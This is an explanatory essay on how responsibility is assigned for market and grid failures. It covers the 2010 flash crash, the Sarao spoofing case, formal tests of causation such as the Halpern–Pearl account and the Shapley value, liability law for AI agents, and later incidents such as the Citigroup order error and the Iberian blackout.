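Aldrich and his co-authors tested the official explanation with more detailed data. They had the ten best price levels on each side of the E-Mini order book, and the orders for SPY on Nasdaq's exchange, recorded to the millisecond or better. They compared 6 May with 9 August 2011, the exchange's busiest day for order messages. The two days had similar price swings and stress until the afternoon, but there was no crash on the second day, so heavy traffic and nervous investors were not enough to cause one.

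They then built a simple simulation. In it, an ordinary trader mostly posts offers and sometimes trades. Two high-frequency traders act the same way unless the price has moved two steps in one direction. Then they take all the best offers and post new ones further in that direction. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times at each setting and counted a price move of more than 5% within a minute as a crash. To represent the big sale, they raised the selling share of the ordinary trader's activity from 50% to about 54%.

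| Chance that the ordinary trader acts next | Runs with a crash | Runs with a crash after adding the big sale |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 20% | 72% | 85% |
| 1% | 97% | 99% |

This is the kind of test Varma had asked for, and it shows that the official explanation is possible. In the model, extra selling makes a crash more likely, but the presence of ordinary traders matters far more. The real sale may have driven some of those traders away, an effect the simulation leaves out. The researchers chose the high-frequency traders' rule because it produces a spiral, so the results can't show that real firms followed a similar rule.

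The same team found a fault in the market's data. Firms that trade SPY away from the exchanges must report each trade to a public feed, and these trades made up 18% of SPY volume that day. At about 2:42:45, some reports began to arrive late. The delay grew until 2:46:18, when it reached 90 seconds and the rules required the trades to be labeled out of sequence. Until then, anyone watching the feed would have seen the price of SPY jump between current and old values. Gaps of more than 50 cents within a quarter of a second occurred 878 times that day, and at most once on each of the other days in the sample.

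Programs that noticed these jumps might reasonably have stopped trading. The paper also suggests that the five-second halt may get too much credit for the recovery, because prices kept falling for about 15 seconds after E-Mini trading resumed and turned up only when the faulty reports paused. But the paper acknowledges that the late reports may equally have been a symptom of frantic trading. The official inquiry also provides some evidence against the theory. Most of the firms its staff interviewed bought price data directly from the exchanges and did not generally rely on the public feed. Varma complained that the staff had not interviewed small investors, who might have relied on delayed prices.

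### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 US authorities announced criminal and civil cases against Sarao. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can trade against them. Other traders see what looks like a large supply of contracts for sale and may lower their prices. According to the criminal complaint, Sarao's program typically placed 600 contracts at each of four price levels, from the fourth to the seventh best offer to sell. Other traders could see these orders, which were unlikely to be filled.

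The CFTC alleged that on the day of the crash Sarao's orders put $170 million to over $200 million of persistent downward pressure on the E-Mini. For a time, they made up 20–29% of the orders on the selling side of the book and nearly equalled all those on the buying side. The agency's enforcement director, Aitan Goelman, described Sarao as significantly responsible for the imbalance of orders, and the imbalance as one of the conditions that led to the crash, which is a much weaker claim than saying that he caused it.

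Aldrich and his co-authors agreed that in the half hour before the crash, offers to sell outnumbered offers to buy by far more than usual, though only at prices some way from the current one. But the imbalance had been similarly high on several days in late April and early May without causing a crash. They then examined 34 days of trading to see whether such imbalances predicted prices. Adding 2,400 contracts at Sarao's usual levels was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent) over the next five seconds. Even if that effect had repeated every five seconds throughout the three and a half minutes of steep decline, it would have added up to less than one of the roughly 500 basis points that the E-Mini fell.

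The economist Terrence Hendershott, an expert for the government, had found a stronger relationship between the order book and later prices. When Aldrich and his co-authors ran a similar test over all ten levels of the order book, the relationship was not statistically significant. At Sarao's levels, it was significant only if they included 6 May itself. That could easily happen if Sarao's program was busy on a day when prices collapsed for other reasons.

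They concluded that it was "highly unlikely" that Sarao had caused the crash. Their evidence supports this, but an average effect measured mostly on ordinary days may understate what a false signal does when real buyers are disappearing. The researchers accept that nobody could later disprove the possibility that some programs reacted to orders deep in the book and that this drove other traders out.

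They also argued that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, he could not have known that his orders would have this effect, since he had allegedly traded the same way on many days without anything similar happening. This mattered for his sentence because the federal guidelines for fraud count only losses that a defendant could reasonably have foreseen.

Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the time he had already spent in jail, plus a year of home detention. Neither offence requires proof that the defendant caused a crash, so the conviction did not settle how much, if at all, he contributed to the crash of 6 May.

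### Facts, causes and what remains open

Nanex and the joint report disagreed about a fact, and the seller's own records were enough to show that Nanex was wrong. The argument over VPIN's record was also about facts, but the two sides could not settle it without first agreeing on a method of calculation. Researchers should in principle be able to find out whether delayed prices made programs withdraw, but they would need to know what those programs were designed to do.

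Some disagreements would remain even with perfect records, because some people ask what started the fall and others ask what made it so deep. The official staff treated the big sale as the trigger that started the chain of reactions. High-frequency traders fit better as an amplifier, since they passed on the selling pressure and added to it but didn't start it. The thin order book was a background condition, and on the CFTC's account so was the imbalance it attributed largely to Sarao.

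*Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) cites an estimate that 95% of the trading at the peak of the crash was a reaction to other trading. This suggests that amplification mattered more than any single order. The estimate does not show which firms should have reacted differently, and Kirilenko and his co-authors found that the fastest firms traded much as they had all week.

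It is harder to know whether the crash would have happened without the big sale. This is a factual question, but it can't be answered from records of the day. Aldrich and his co-authors point out that nobody can rerun 6 May with one participant removed. Their comparison with August 2011 is a poor substitute, because the two days differed in more ways than the presence of one seller.

Most of the studies now agree that no economic news explains such a sudden fall and recovery. They also agree that the big seller sold an unusually large amount in a short time, when the market was already under strain, and that the usual intermediaries could hold far too little of it. Most find that high-frequency traders did not start the fall, but they agree less about how much these traders worsened it. In later crashes, high-frequency traders have also added to the overreaction when several shares fell at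 once, apparently because they feared trading against people who knew more.

There is no similar agreement on whether the sale was enough to cause the crash under those conditions, or whether the breakdown of arbitrage was a cause or a symptom. It is also uncertain how much the five-second halt contributed to the recovery. Almost six years after the crash, WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* noted that nobody knew exactly what had happened.

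The choice among these explanations affects what regulators do. If spoofing contributed materially to the crash, prosecuting more spoofers should make another crash less likely. Aldrich and his co-authors feared that regulators would treat such prosecutions as a substitute for changing how the markets work.

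## Tests of causation when several systems contribute

Researchers' disagreement over the 2010 flash crash was partly about what counts as a cause, and a hypothetical example shows why better data would not have settled that part. Five trading agents from five companies each sell 30 units on the same afternoon, in a market that breaks once sales reach 100 units. Total sales are 150, so the market breaks. Even when everyone agrees on these facts, the main tests of causation give different answers about which agent broke the market.

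### The but-for test

Something is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If any one of the five agents were absent, the other four would still sell 120 units and the market would still break. So none of the five is a but-for cause, and each company can truthfully say that its agent made no difference. This is a case of overdetermination, because there were more contributions than were needed to cause the harm.

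The test gives a different result for groups. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) define a set of actions as a but-for cause if the harm would not have happened without it and no smaller part of the set passes the same test. Removing any two of the five agents reduces sales to 90, and the market holds. Under this version there are ten causes, one for each possible pair, and every agent belongs to four of them.

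### The Halpern–Pearl account of actual cause

In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more permissive test. They describe a situation using variables, such as whether agent 1 sold, and equations for how some variables depend on others. An investigator may then apply the but-for test to a slightly altered situation. If agent 2 had stayed out of the market, sales would have been 120, and without agent 1 as well they would have been 90. Agent 1 is therefore an actual cause of the break, and by the same reasoning so is each of the other four.

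If investigators could imagine any change they liked, almost anything would count as a cause. In the usual example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Most people would call only Suzy's throw a cause. Halpern and Pearl get this answer by adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle and requiring the candidate cause to remain sufficient when those variables are held at their actual values. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so his throw fails the test. A sell order that reached an exchange just after trading had stopped would fail for the same reason.

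Suppose A loads B's gun, B doesn't fire it, and C shoots the prisoner with another gun. Under Halpern and Pearl's 2001 definition, A's loading of the unused gun counted as a cause of the death, and they tightened the definition in 2005 because of cases like this. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) went further by letting an investigator hold other variables only at their actual values. Agent 2 did sell, so the investigator can no longer suppose that it stayed out. No single agent is now a cause of the break, but each pair of agents is, and each agent is only "part of a cause".

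Being called part of a cause does not clear a company. Halpern notes that parts of causes have much the same role in the new version as causes had in the old ones. The result also depends on how the investigator sets up the model. In Halpern's example, either lightning or an arsonist's match would have been enough to start a forest fire. The two are parts of a cause if the model records only whether the forest burned. Each becomes a full cause if the model has separate variables for a fire started by lightning alone, by the match alone and by both. Likewise, the five sellers become full causes if the model distinguishes a break with all five selling from a break with only four. Halpern defends this by arguing that whoever adds such variables cares how the harm came about. He also concedes that he knows no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one.

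These models also exclude feedback, so if one variable affects a second, the second can't affect the first. This limits their use for crashes like the one in 2010, when the big seller's program and the firms around it were reacting to one another. An investigator can represent feedback by giving each program a separate variable for each moment, but a few minutes of fast trading would then need an enormous number of variables.

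### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no test of causation with a degree of responsibility. An agent's degree is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the fewest changes that would make the harm depend on that agent. An agent that is not a cause gets 0. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch sides before any other vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive and has degree 1.

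For the five sellers, *k* is 1, because one other agent must drop out before a given agent matters. Each seller therefore has a degree of 1/2. The five degrees add up to 2.5 rather than 1, so a court could not use them to divide a bill. Du and Chen (2026) apply the idea to Halpern's later definition in *Audita*, a proposed system for auditing robots and AI agents that work together. They also give each of two sufficient commands a degree of 1/2, and they warn that such degrees are not shares.

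Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what someone knew or should have known. They define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected before acting. Suppose one of the trading companies had good reason to think there was a 10% chance that the other four agents would all sell that afternoon, and a 90% chance that none would. Its degree of responsibility would be 1/2 in the first case and zero in the second, so its degree of blame is 10% of 1/2, or 1/20. If everyone in the industry knew that such agents tend to sell together, its degree of blame for the same trade could be close to 1/2.

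### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, does assign each agent a share. The calculation assumes that the five agents arrive at the market one at a time in a random order. The agent whose arrival first brings total sales to 100 units or more gets all the credit for the break, and each agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. If each agent sells 30 units, the fourth to arrive always breaks the market. Every agent is equally likely to arrive fourth, so each gets 1/5.

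In general, with *n* agents, agent *i*'s value is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every group *S* of the other agents, |*S*| is the number of agents in the group, and *v* is 1 if a group's sales break the market and 0 if they don't. For a seller of 30 units, only the four groups of three others count. Each has a weight of 1/20, so the sum is again 1/5.

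Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, list four properties as reasons to use the Shapley value. The values add up to the whole effect, interchangeable contributors get equal values, and a contributor that never makes a difference gets zero. When two problems are combined, each contributor's value is the sum of its values in the separate problems. These are sensible rules for dividing an amount, but they don't prove that anyone ought to pay it.

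Degree of responsibility and Shapley value can also rank contributors differently. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) describes a case with three players in which players 1 and 3 together, or 2 and 3 together, are responsible for an outcome. All three have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both pairs. If any group that includes one of these pairs can produce the outcome, player 3 has a Shapley value of 2/3, and players 1 and 2 each have a value of 1/6.

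### One large seller and four small ones

Now suppose one agent sells 80 units and the other four sell 10 each, for a total of 120. The large seller is a but-for cause, because sales would have been 40 without it. None of the small sellers is a but-for cause, because removing any one of them would still have left sales at 110.

The small sellers still count under the other tests. If two of them had stayed out, sales would have been exactly 100, and the market would not have broken without each of the remaining two. For a small seller, *k* is therefore 2 and the degree of responsibility is 1/3. Under Halpern's later definition, the large seller is a cause by itself, and so is any group of three small sellers. In the Shapley calculation, the large seller breaks the market whenever it arrives third, fourth or fifth, so its share is 3/5.

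| Test | Each of five equal sellers | Seller of 80 | Each seller of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test, one agent at a time | not a cause | cause | not a cause |
| Actual cause, 2001 version | cause | cause | cause |
| Actual cause, 2015 version | part of a cause | cause | part of a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Shapley value | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/10 |

The numbers are sensitive to details such as the breaking point, which in a real market is an estimate that changes by the minute. If the market could absorb one more unit and broke only at 101, the large seller's Shapley value would drop from 3/5 to 2/5, and each small seller's degree of responsibility would rise from 1/3 to 1/2, even though the agents would have behaved in exactly the same way.

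### Agents that react to one another

Unlike the five sellers, who act once and ignore each other, real agents make many decisions and respond to what others do, which makes causation harder to test. Triantafyllou and his co-authors illustrate the difficulties with poisoning stories. In one, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and will use the second only if the water isn't poisoned yet. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, and the victim dies. Without that act the victim would still have died, because the assassin would have used the second chance. Under the but-for test, the cause is therefore a strange pair of decisions, to poison the water and later not to poison it. The later Halpern–Pearl definition handles this well, since an investigator can hold the second decision fixed at what it actually was and find that the first was the cause.

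That definition does worse in another of their stories. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the water, and an assassin who is watching puts poison in the wine. If an investigator holds the assassin's choice fixed, the victim would have lived if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, so the bodyguard's act counts as a cause of death. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard could not have saved the victim. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined situation. They treat decisions that agents would have made with different information as background conditions.

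One study compared definitions of causation on a card game in which the players took 12 actions in total. In most games, the later Halpern–Pearl definition produced at least 13 causes, and at least two actions counted as causes even though the player would have had different information. Correcting these problems changed the players' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change was 50–112%, depending on the formula.

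They also found that Chockler and Halpern's formula creates a perverse incentive. An assassin who would have tried only once has a degree of responsibility of 1, but one who would have tried again has a degree of only 1/2. A trading program that resubmits every blocked order would get the same reduction. They propose a formula that removes this reduction and considers all the causes an agent belongs to, but it still needs a reliable model of what every agent would have done. When agents act partly at random, several models can fit the same record and imply different answers about what would have happened.

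These tests also take a lot of computing. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a tree search to find causes with less of it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a tool that reruns an AI agent's failed task with one step resampled, to see how much the chance of failure changes.

Tang and colleagues applied the Shapley value to crashes in a simulated market with ten language-model agents. They scored each action by rerunning the market with different sets of actions replaced by ones that experts had labelled safe. Replacing the ten highest-scoring actions lowered their measure of market risk by 51–78%, depending on the language model, whereas replacing ten random actions lowered it by at most 8%. The method was much less reliable in a simulated economy, where replacing the three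 highest-scoring actions raised the risk by 32% with one model. The scores also depend on which actions the experts consider safe, so the experts come close to deciding in advance what a careful agent would do.

They conclude that a few agents usually drive such events, since the Gini coefficient of the agents' scores, which is 0 when all scores are equal, often exceeded 0.4. The Shapley values for one seller of 80 and four of 10 have a Gini coefficient of 0.4, yet the four small sellers account for two-fifths of the effect. A concentrated result therefore does not mean that the other agents were irrelevant.

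Leaving agents out of the analysis can also change the result. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) applies a faster relative of the Shapley value to 1.67 million users of the social network Bluesky. For one topic, the tenth of users with the most followers received 24% of the total attribution. In samples of 100 drawn from the most visible accounts, the same group received 48%. According to the paper, a user's large share does not imply that the outcome would have been different without that user.

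### How courts deal with several contributors

Courts also go beyond the but-for test. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law on civil wrongs, describes three people who carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain and push it over. It treats each of them as a cause, even though any two would have been enough. The five sellers are in the same position, except that nobody has shown they were careless.

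The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test for such cases, which counts a contribution as a cause if it is a "necessary element of a sufficient set". Any four of the five equal sellers are enough to break the market, but three are not, so all five pass. Halpern (2014) compares this test with structural equations in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*. Du and Chen prove that their method agrees with the test as long as adding a contribution can never prevent the harm. That condition would fail in a market where some agents buy while others sell.

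Passing a causal test is not enough to establish liability. Like negligence law, *Audita* separately considers whether an agent had a duty, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach made a difference and what harm resulted. If none of the five sellers broke a rule, Du and Chen would find all of them involved but none culpable. Their guarantees also require a signed record of every message through which agents influence each other. The five sellers affect one another only through the price, so they may send no messages to record.

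Under joint and several liability, an investor who lost money could sue whichever of the five companies had the most money, but in a negligence case the investor would have to show that this company was careless. California, for example, has limited the rule since 1986, so that a defendant there pays only its own share of losses such as pain and suffering.

Alternative liability helps when the victim cannot tell which careless person did the damage. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the direction of a third man, and a pellet hit his eye. He sued both but couldn't prove whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not done it, and held both liable when neither could.

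In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff told the same court that she had developed cancer because her mother took the drug DES during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she couldn't identify which one made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could show that it had not made those pills. This approach, called market-share liability, assumes that the products are interchangeable and have the same defect.

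Both cases deal with missing evidence about who caused the harm, but in the five-seller market everyone knows who sold what. The cases could help a victim if two careless companies had each sent a faulty order and lost the records of which order went through. Market-share liability seems a poor fit for AI agents from different developers, because the agents may behave differently. If the agents are all copies of one model, the victim already knows who built it and doesn't need market-share liability to identify the developer.

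The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers software, including AI systems. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A court can presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. A court can also order a company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the company refuses. When several companies are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable.

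The directive suits a chain of reactions that starts with one faulty product. A court can also consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people may use alongside the one in question, so an agent that fails badly whenever it interacts with similar agents might count as defective. But if each agent is as safe as the public is entitled to expect, the court has no defect to presume. The directive covers individuals' injuries, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, so investors could not use it to recover losses from a crash.

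### When one agent chooses another

These doctrines mostly assume that people decided which products or workers to combine. In June 2026 Anita Srinivasan, a master's student in law, argued on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that AI agents undermine this assumption. One company's coordinating agent can pass a task to a second company's agent, which calls on a third company's, without any person having chosen that combination.

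She sees three difficulties. Product liability distinguishes the maker of a part from the firm that assembles the product, but here a program assembles the system while running. Employers are liable for what their workers do on the job, but that requires someone who authorised the work. Courts can hold several wrongdoers liable together, but a victim needs records of what passed between the agents to show what each contributed. She proposes compulsory records of every handover, a verifiable identity for each agent and explicit rules for dividing liability. One option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible, unless that developer proves otherwise.

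Authorisation may be a less serious difficulty than she suggests. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, explains that an influential summary of US agency law describes a program as its user's instrument, so a company can't treat its own software as a disobedient employee. It is still unclear whose instrument the third agent was. Better records would help answer this, but the five-seller example shows that even complete records don't determine how to divide liability. Only Srinivasan's proposal for allocation rules addresses how to divide it.

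Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, published three months before her post, offer a possible answer. They propose that courts judge the people behind an AI system by examining how it works, without treating it as a legal person. The system's pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its ability to predict consequences for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. A graph of the links between people, companies and AI systems would help a court divide culpability among developers, deployers and users. For the five sellers, a court could ask whether each agent had a price limit and could anticipate that others would sell. This could reveal carelessness that the companies conceal in their own statements. But if all five agents had reasonable safeguards, the court would have no culpability to divide.

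### California's AB 316 and the federal bill

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Its wording removes this defence from all such companies, although Srinivasan objects that it does not specify which of several companies loses it. The more serious limitation is that defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability and point to other parties' fault. Each of the five trading companies could therefore argue that the market would have broken even without its agent.

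On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a federal bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to the law firm Dickinson Wright, developers of AI agents and the businesses that run them could face civil and criminal liability under the bill when the agents hack into computers. Existing hacking laws generally require someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing. The firm also reports that one large AI provider's updated contract terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term can determine which of the two companies bears a loss, but it generally can't bind an injured person who never signed it.

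The bill addresses the problem of intent for acts that would be wrong if a person did them. Placing an ordinary sell order is not such an act, even when many other agents place one at the same time.

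## Other observed failures, and whether anyone was held responsible

The inquiry into the 2010 crash found a trigger but accused nobody. Outcomes varied after later failures in bond, share, electricity, fuel and rental markets, and the quality of the records explains surprisingly little of the variation.

### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

On 15 October 2014 the price of US government debt, known as Treasury securities, jumped and fell back within twelve minutes. A bond's yield, the return it gives at the current price, moves in the opposite direction to its price. The yield on the ten-year security dropped from 2.02% at 9:33:19 am to 1.86% at 9:39:39, and was back at 1.99% by 9:44:35. No news explained the move. Over the whole day the yield ranged over 0.37 percentage points. Its daily range had been wider only three times since 1998, each time after a major policy announcement.

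Staff from five US agencies published their findings almost nine months later, in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015). They had orders and trades timed to the millisecond or better from the two main electronic platforms for Treasuries and from the futures exchange, and they could match them to named firms. They also had the same data for 16 other days, four of them volatile, which allowed the kind of comparison that Varma had found missing from the official account of the 2010 crash.

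Investigators looked for a mistaken order, an exceptionally large one or a firm in distress, and found none. There were purchases of 3,000 futures contracts at 9:33:45 and 2,100 at 9:34:07, but orders of that size were common on the other days and rarely moved prices much. No group of firms changed its holdings enough to explain the swing. Weak retail sales figures had come out at 8:30, an hour before the swing began. Judging by earlier surprises of that size, they should have lowered the yield by about 0.02 percentage points.

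The staff did find that the market had become thin. Most of the standing orders came from banks' dealers and from principal trading firms, which trade with their own money and almost entirely by computer program. As prices became more volatile, both groups protected themselves. The trading firms offered smaller quantities, while the dealers widened the gap between their buying and selling prices and briefly stopped offering to sell on the main platforms. Between 9:30 and 9:45, standing orders for the ten-year security were about a fifth of their usual level, though trading volume was 6 to 10 times higher than normal.

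Some of the trading firms' algorithms kept supplying orders throughout. Others amplified the swing by buying as prices rose and selling as they fell. The staff compared each trade with the position the algorithm already held and found that most of the aggressive purchases increased the firm's exposure, which suggests they were not harmless hedging of recent sales to other buyers.

At about 9:39, the price rose close enough to some large sell orders that they appeared among the ten price levels futures traders can see. The price then began to fall, although most of those orders never traded. Other traders may have reacted just to seeing the orders, but the staff claimed only that the orders' appearance coincided with the price's fall.

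The 2014 inquiry found no single apparent cause, although it had better records than the 2010 inquiry in several respects. The investigators called their findings preliminary. Their data left out trades between dealers and their customers, as well as interest-rate swaps and options, so they may have missed a trigger. Some market participants suspected that dealers had to buy Treasuries to hedge options as volatility rose. Five years after the report, two Federal Reserve economists examined the market for mortgage-backed securities on the same day (Harkrader and Puglia (2020), in *Retrospective*).

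### A number in the wrong field at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell European shares worth $58 million. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the one for the value in dollars, so the system created an order to sell 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

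Several safeguards then failed. A price feed was down, so the software used a default price of −1 per unit and displayed a value of −58,000,000. The trader, who had expected to see 58 million, carried on. A window then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader dismissed most of them with one click. Limits that nobody could override stopped orders worth $248 billion, but most of the rest went to a program that sells gradually over the day.

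That program had sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries by the time the trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30, 14 minutes after sending it. Within the first five minutes, an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4% from its previous close.

Meanwhile, another Citigroup desk was trying to find out why the market was falling. It was covering for the team that normally monitored such orders and had received 284 alerts about them. Its staff telephoned other desks, consulted newswires and answered clients' questions. They learned of their own firm's involvement only after the cancellation, when a senior manager told them. An organisation can therefore hold the evidence that it has contributed to a harm without knowing at the time that it has done so.

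Two years later, the FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large banks, fined it £33,880,000 (*Final Notice*, 2024). The barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), one of whose members advised the PRA, describes this as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. Citigroup did not dispute the findings, according to the law firm Foot Anstey's *Enforcement Watch*. The trader discovered the mistake the morning it happened, so the two-year delay can't have been due to difficulty identifying who made it.

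The case against Citigroup clearly meets the but-for test, because the FCA found that an absolute limit on the total value of an order would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013. It is less clear how much of the market's fall Citigroup caused. Its sales were worth about a third as much as the big sale in 2010 and were spread over many exchanges, and other traders' reactions probably deepened the fall. The FCA wrote only that the sales coincided with the fall.

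UK rules require a trading firm to have effective controls against erroneous orders and against systems that may contribute to a disorderly market. Citigroup's poor controls broke those rules regardless of how the other firms' programs behaved, so the regulators did not need to settle that point.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, Spain had been using 25,638 megawatts, and operators took 16 hours to restore power there and 12 hours in Portugal. It was the first blackout in Europe in which excessive voltage made power plants disconnect one after another.

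Voltage on a grid depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Power plants can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. Lightly loaded transmission lines tend to raise the voltage.

The voltage had been varying noticeably since 10:30 that morning, and the grid was also oscillating. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the association of European grid operators, explains how the responses to the oscillations helped raise the voltage. The French and Spanish operators calmed the oscillations with an agreed procedure, but this left some lines less heavily loaded, which raised the voltage. The voltage had at times been low during the oscillations, so operators had to disconnect shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power. Reconnecting them manually took time, and at 12:32 only about 58%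 of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use.

Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so when their output fell, they absorbed less, even if the voltage was already too high. Some conventional plants also failed to follow the reactive-power levels the rules required.

At 12:32:57, plants producing 355 megawatts in Granada disconnected. Another 727 megawatts followed in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts in five provinces a second later. Protection systems disconnect a plant when the voltage threatens its equipment. But a disconnected plant stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and the next plant disconnects. The first three losses totaled only about 8% of Spain's demand. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, the peninsula had lost its alternating-current links with France and Morocco. Automatic systems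 cut off customers to save the grid, but they could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage.

The trading firms whose systems paused in 2010 had likewise protected themselves and left everyone else worse off. In Spain, however, some systems were not working as they should. ENTSO-E found that many plants' protection settings departed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. The rules also had weaknesses. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on lines for which Portugal's limit was 420, which left little room between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which plants would disconnect. The rules for conventional plants did not specify how quickly they had to respond to changes in voltage, and plants that missed their targets faced no economic consequences.

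European law requires an expert panel to investigate a blackout of this size. The panel first met on 12 May 2025 and published a factual report on 3 October, based on data from plants, large users and grid operators (ENTSO-E's *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025)). Its final report followed on 20 March 2026, nearly eleven months after the blackout. Experts from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators led the panel, but it also included members from two Spanish organisations whose own conduct was open to question. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists 49 members, including one from Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, and three from the CNMC, the energy regulator.

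The panel attributed the blackout to many interacting factors (ENTSO-E (2026)). It did not assign liability, which it left to the national authorities.

### Red Eléctrica against the generators

The Spanish government and Red Eléctrica blamed the companies that own the power plants for not controlling the voltage. In September 2026 Joan Groizard, the secretary of state for energy, told a parliamentary inquiry that the rules had been clear but companies had to obey them, according to Diario Córdoba's *El Gobierno exime de culpa a la CNMC por el apagón* (2026). The European panel listed the generators' shortcomings alongside the slow reactors, the high voltage limit and several other factors, so the newspaper goes too far when it says the panel also held the generators responsible.

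A member of the same inquiry, at the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of parliament, said that Iberdrola and other firms had warned the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, about oscillations and abnormal voltages in the days before the blackout and that morning. If so, Red Eléctrica had some of the information it needed to prepare.

The regulator, the CNMC, had taken almost five years to approve a rule that lets renewable plants control voltage. Groizard defended the CNMC and attributed the delay to opposition from companies with an economic interest in it. He also admitted that nobody had considered the rule very urgent, because nobody had imagined that poor voltage control could black out the whole country.

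On 17 April 2026 the CNMC opened penalty proceedings against Red Eléctrica and 19 more against power plants, including some owned by Endesa, Iberdrola, Naturgy and Repsol (Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026)). It alleged that Red Eléctrica had failed in its duties as operator (Ara's *Competition opens new files for infractions similar to those of the blackout*). A week later, the CNMC announced further cases, some about conduct on other days, and stressed that the alleged breaches did not in themselves mean that any company had caused the blackout (CNMC, 2026).

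In October 2026 the regulator, the CNMC, expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). By early December it had calculated the first fines, for minor infringements (El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026)). Only three cases concerned very serious infringements, and two of these were against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia. Even if the CNMC wins every case, it will establish who broke which rule without settling who caused the blackout.

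### German fuel prices

Some harms develop too slowly for anyone to notice a distinct event. Pricing software became widely available to German fuel stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examined how stations' margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices, changed afterward. Detailed price histories were available because German stations must report price changes to the competition authority.

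These records did not show who used the software, so the economists looked for structural breaks, dates on which a station's pricing changed abruptly. For example, a station might begin to change its prices much more often or react faster to a rival. Because one measure might shift for an unrelated reason, they looked for breaks in several measures within about four weeks of one another. In an early version of the study, about 30% of stations met this condition. Most of the breaks came in mid-2017, when the software was spreading, which supports the method, though the researchers may still have misclassified some stations.

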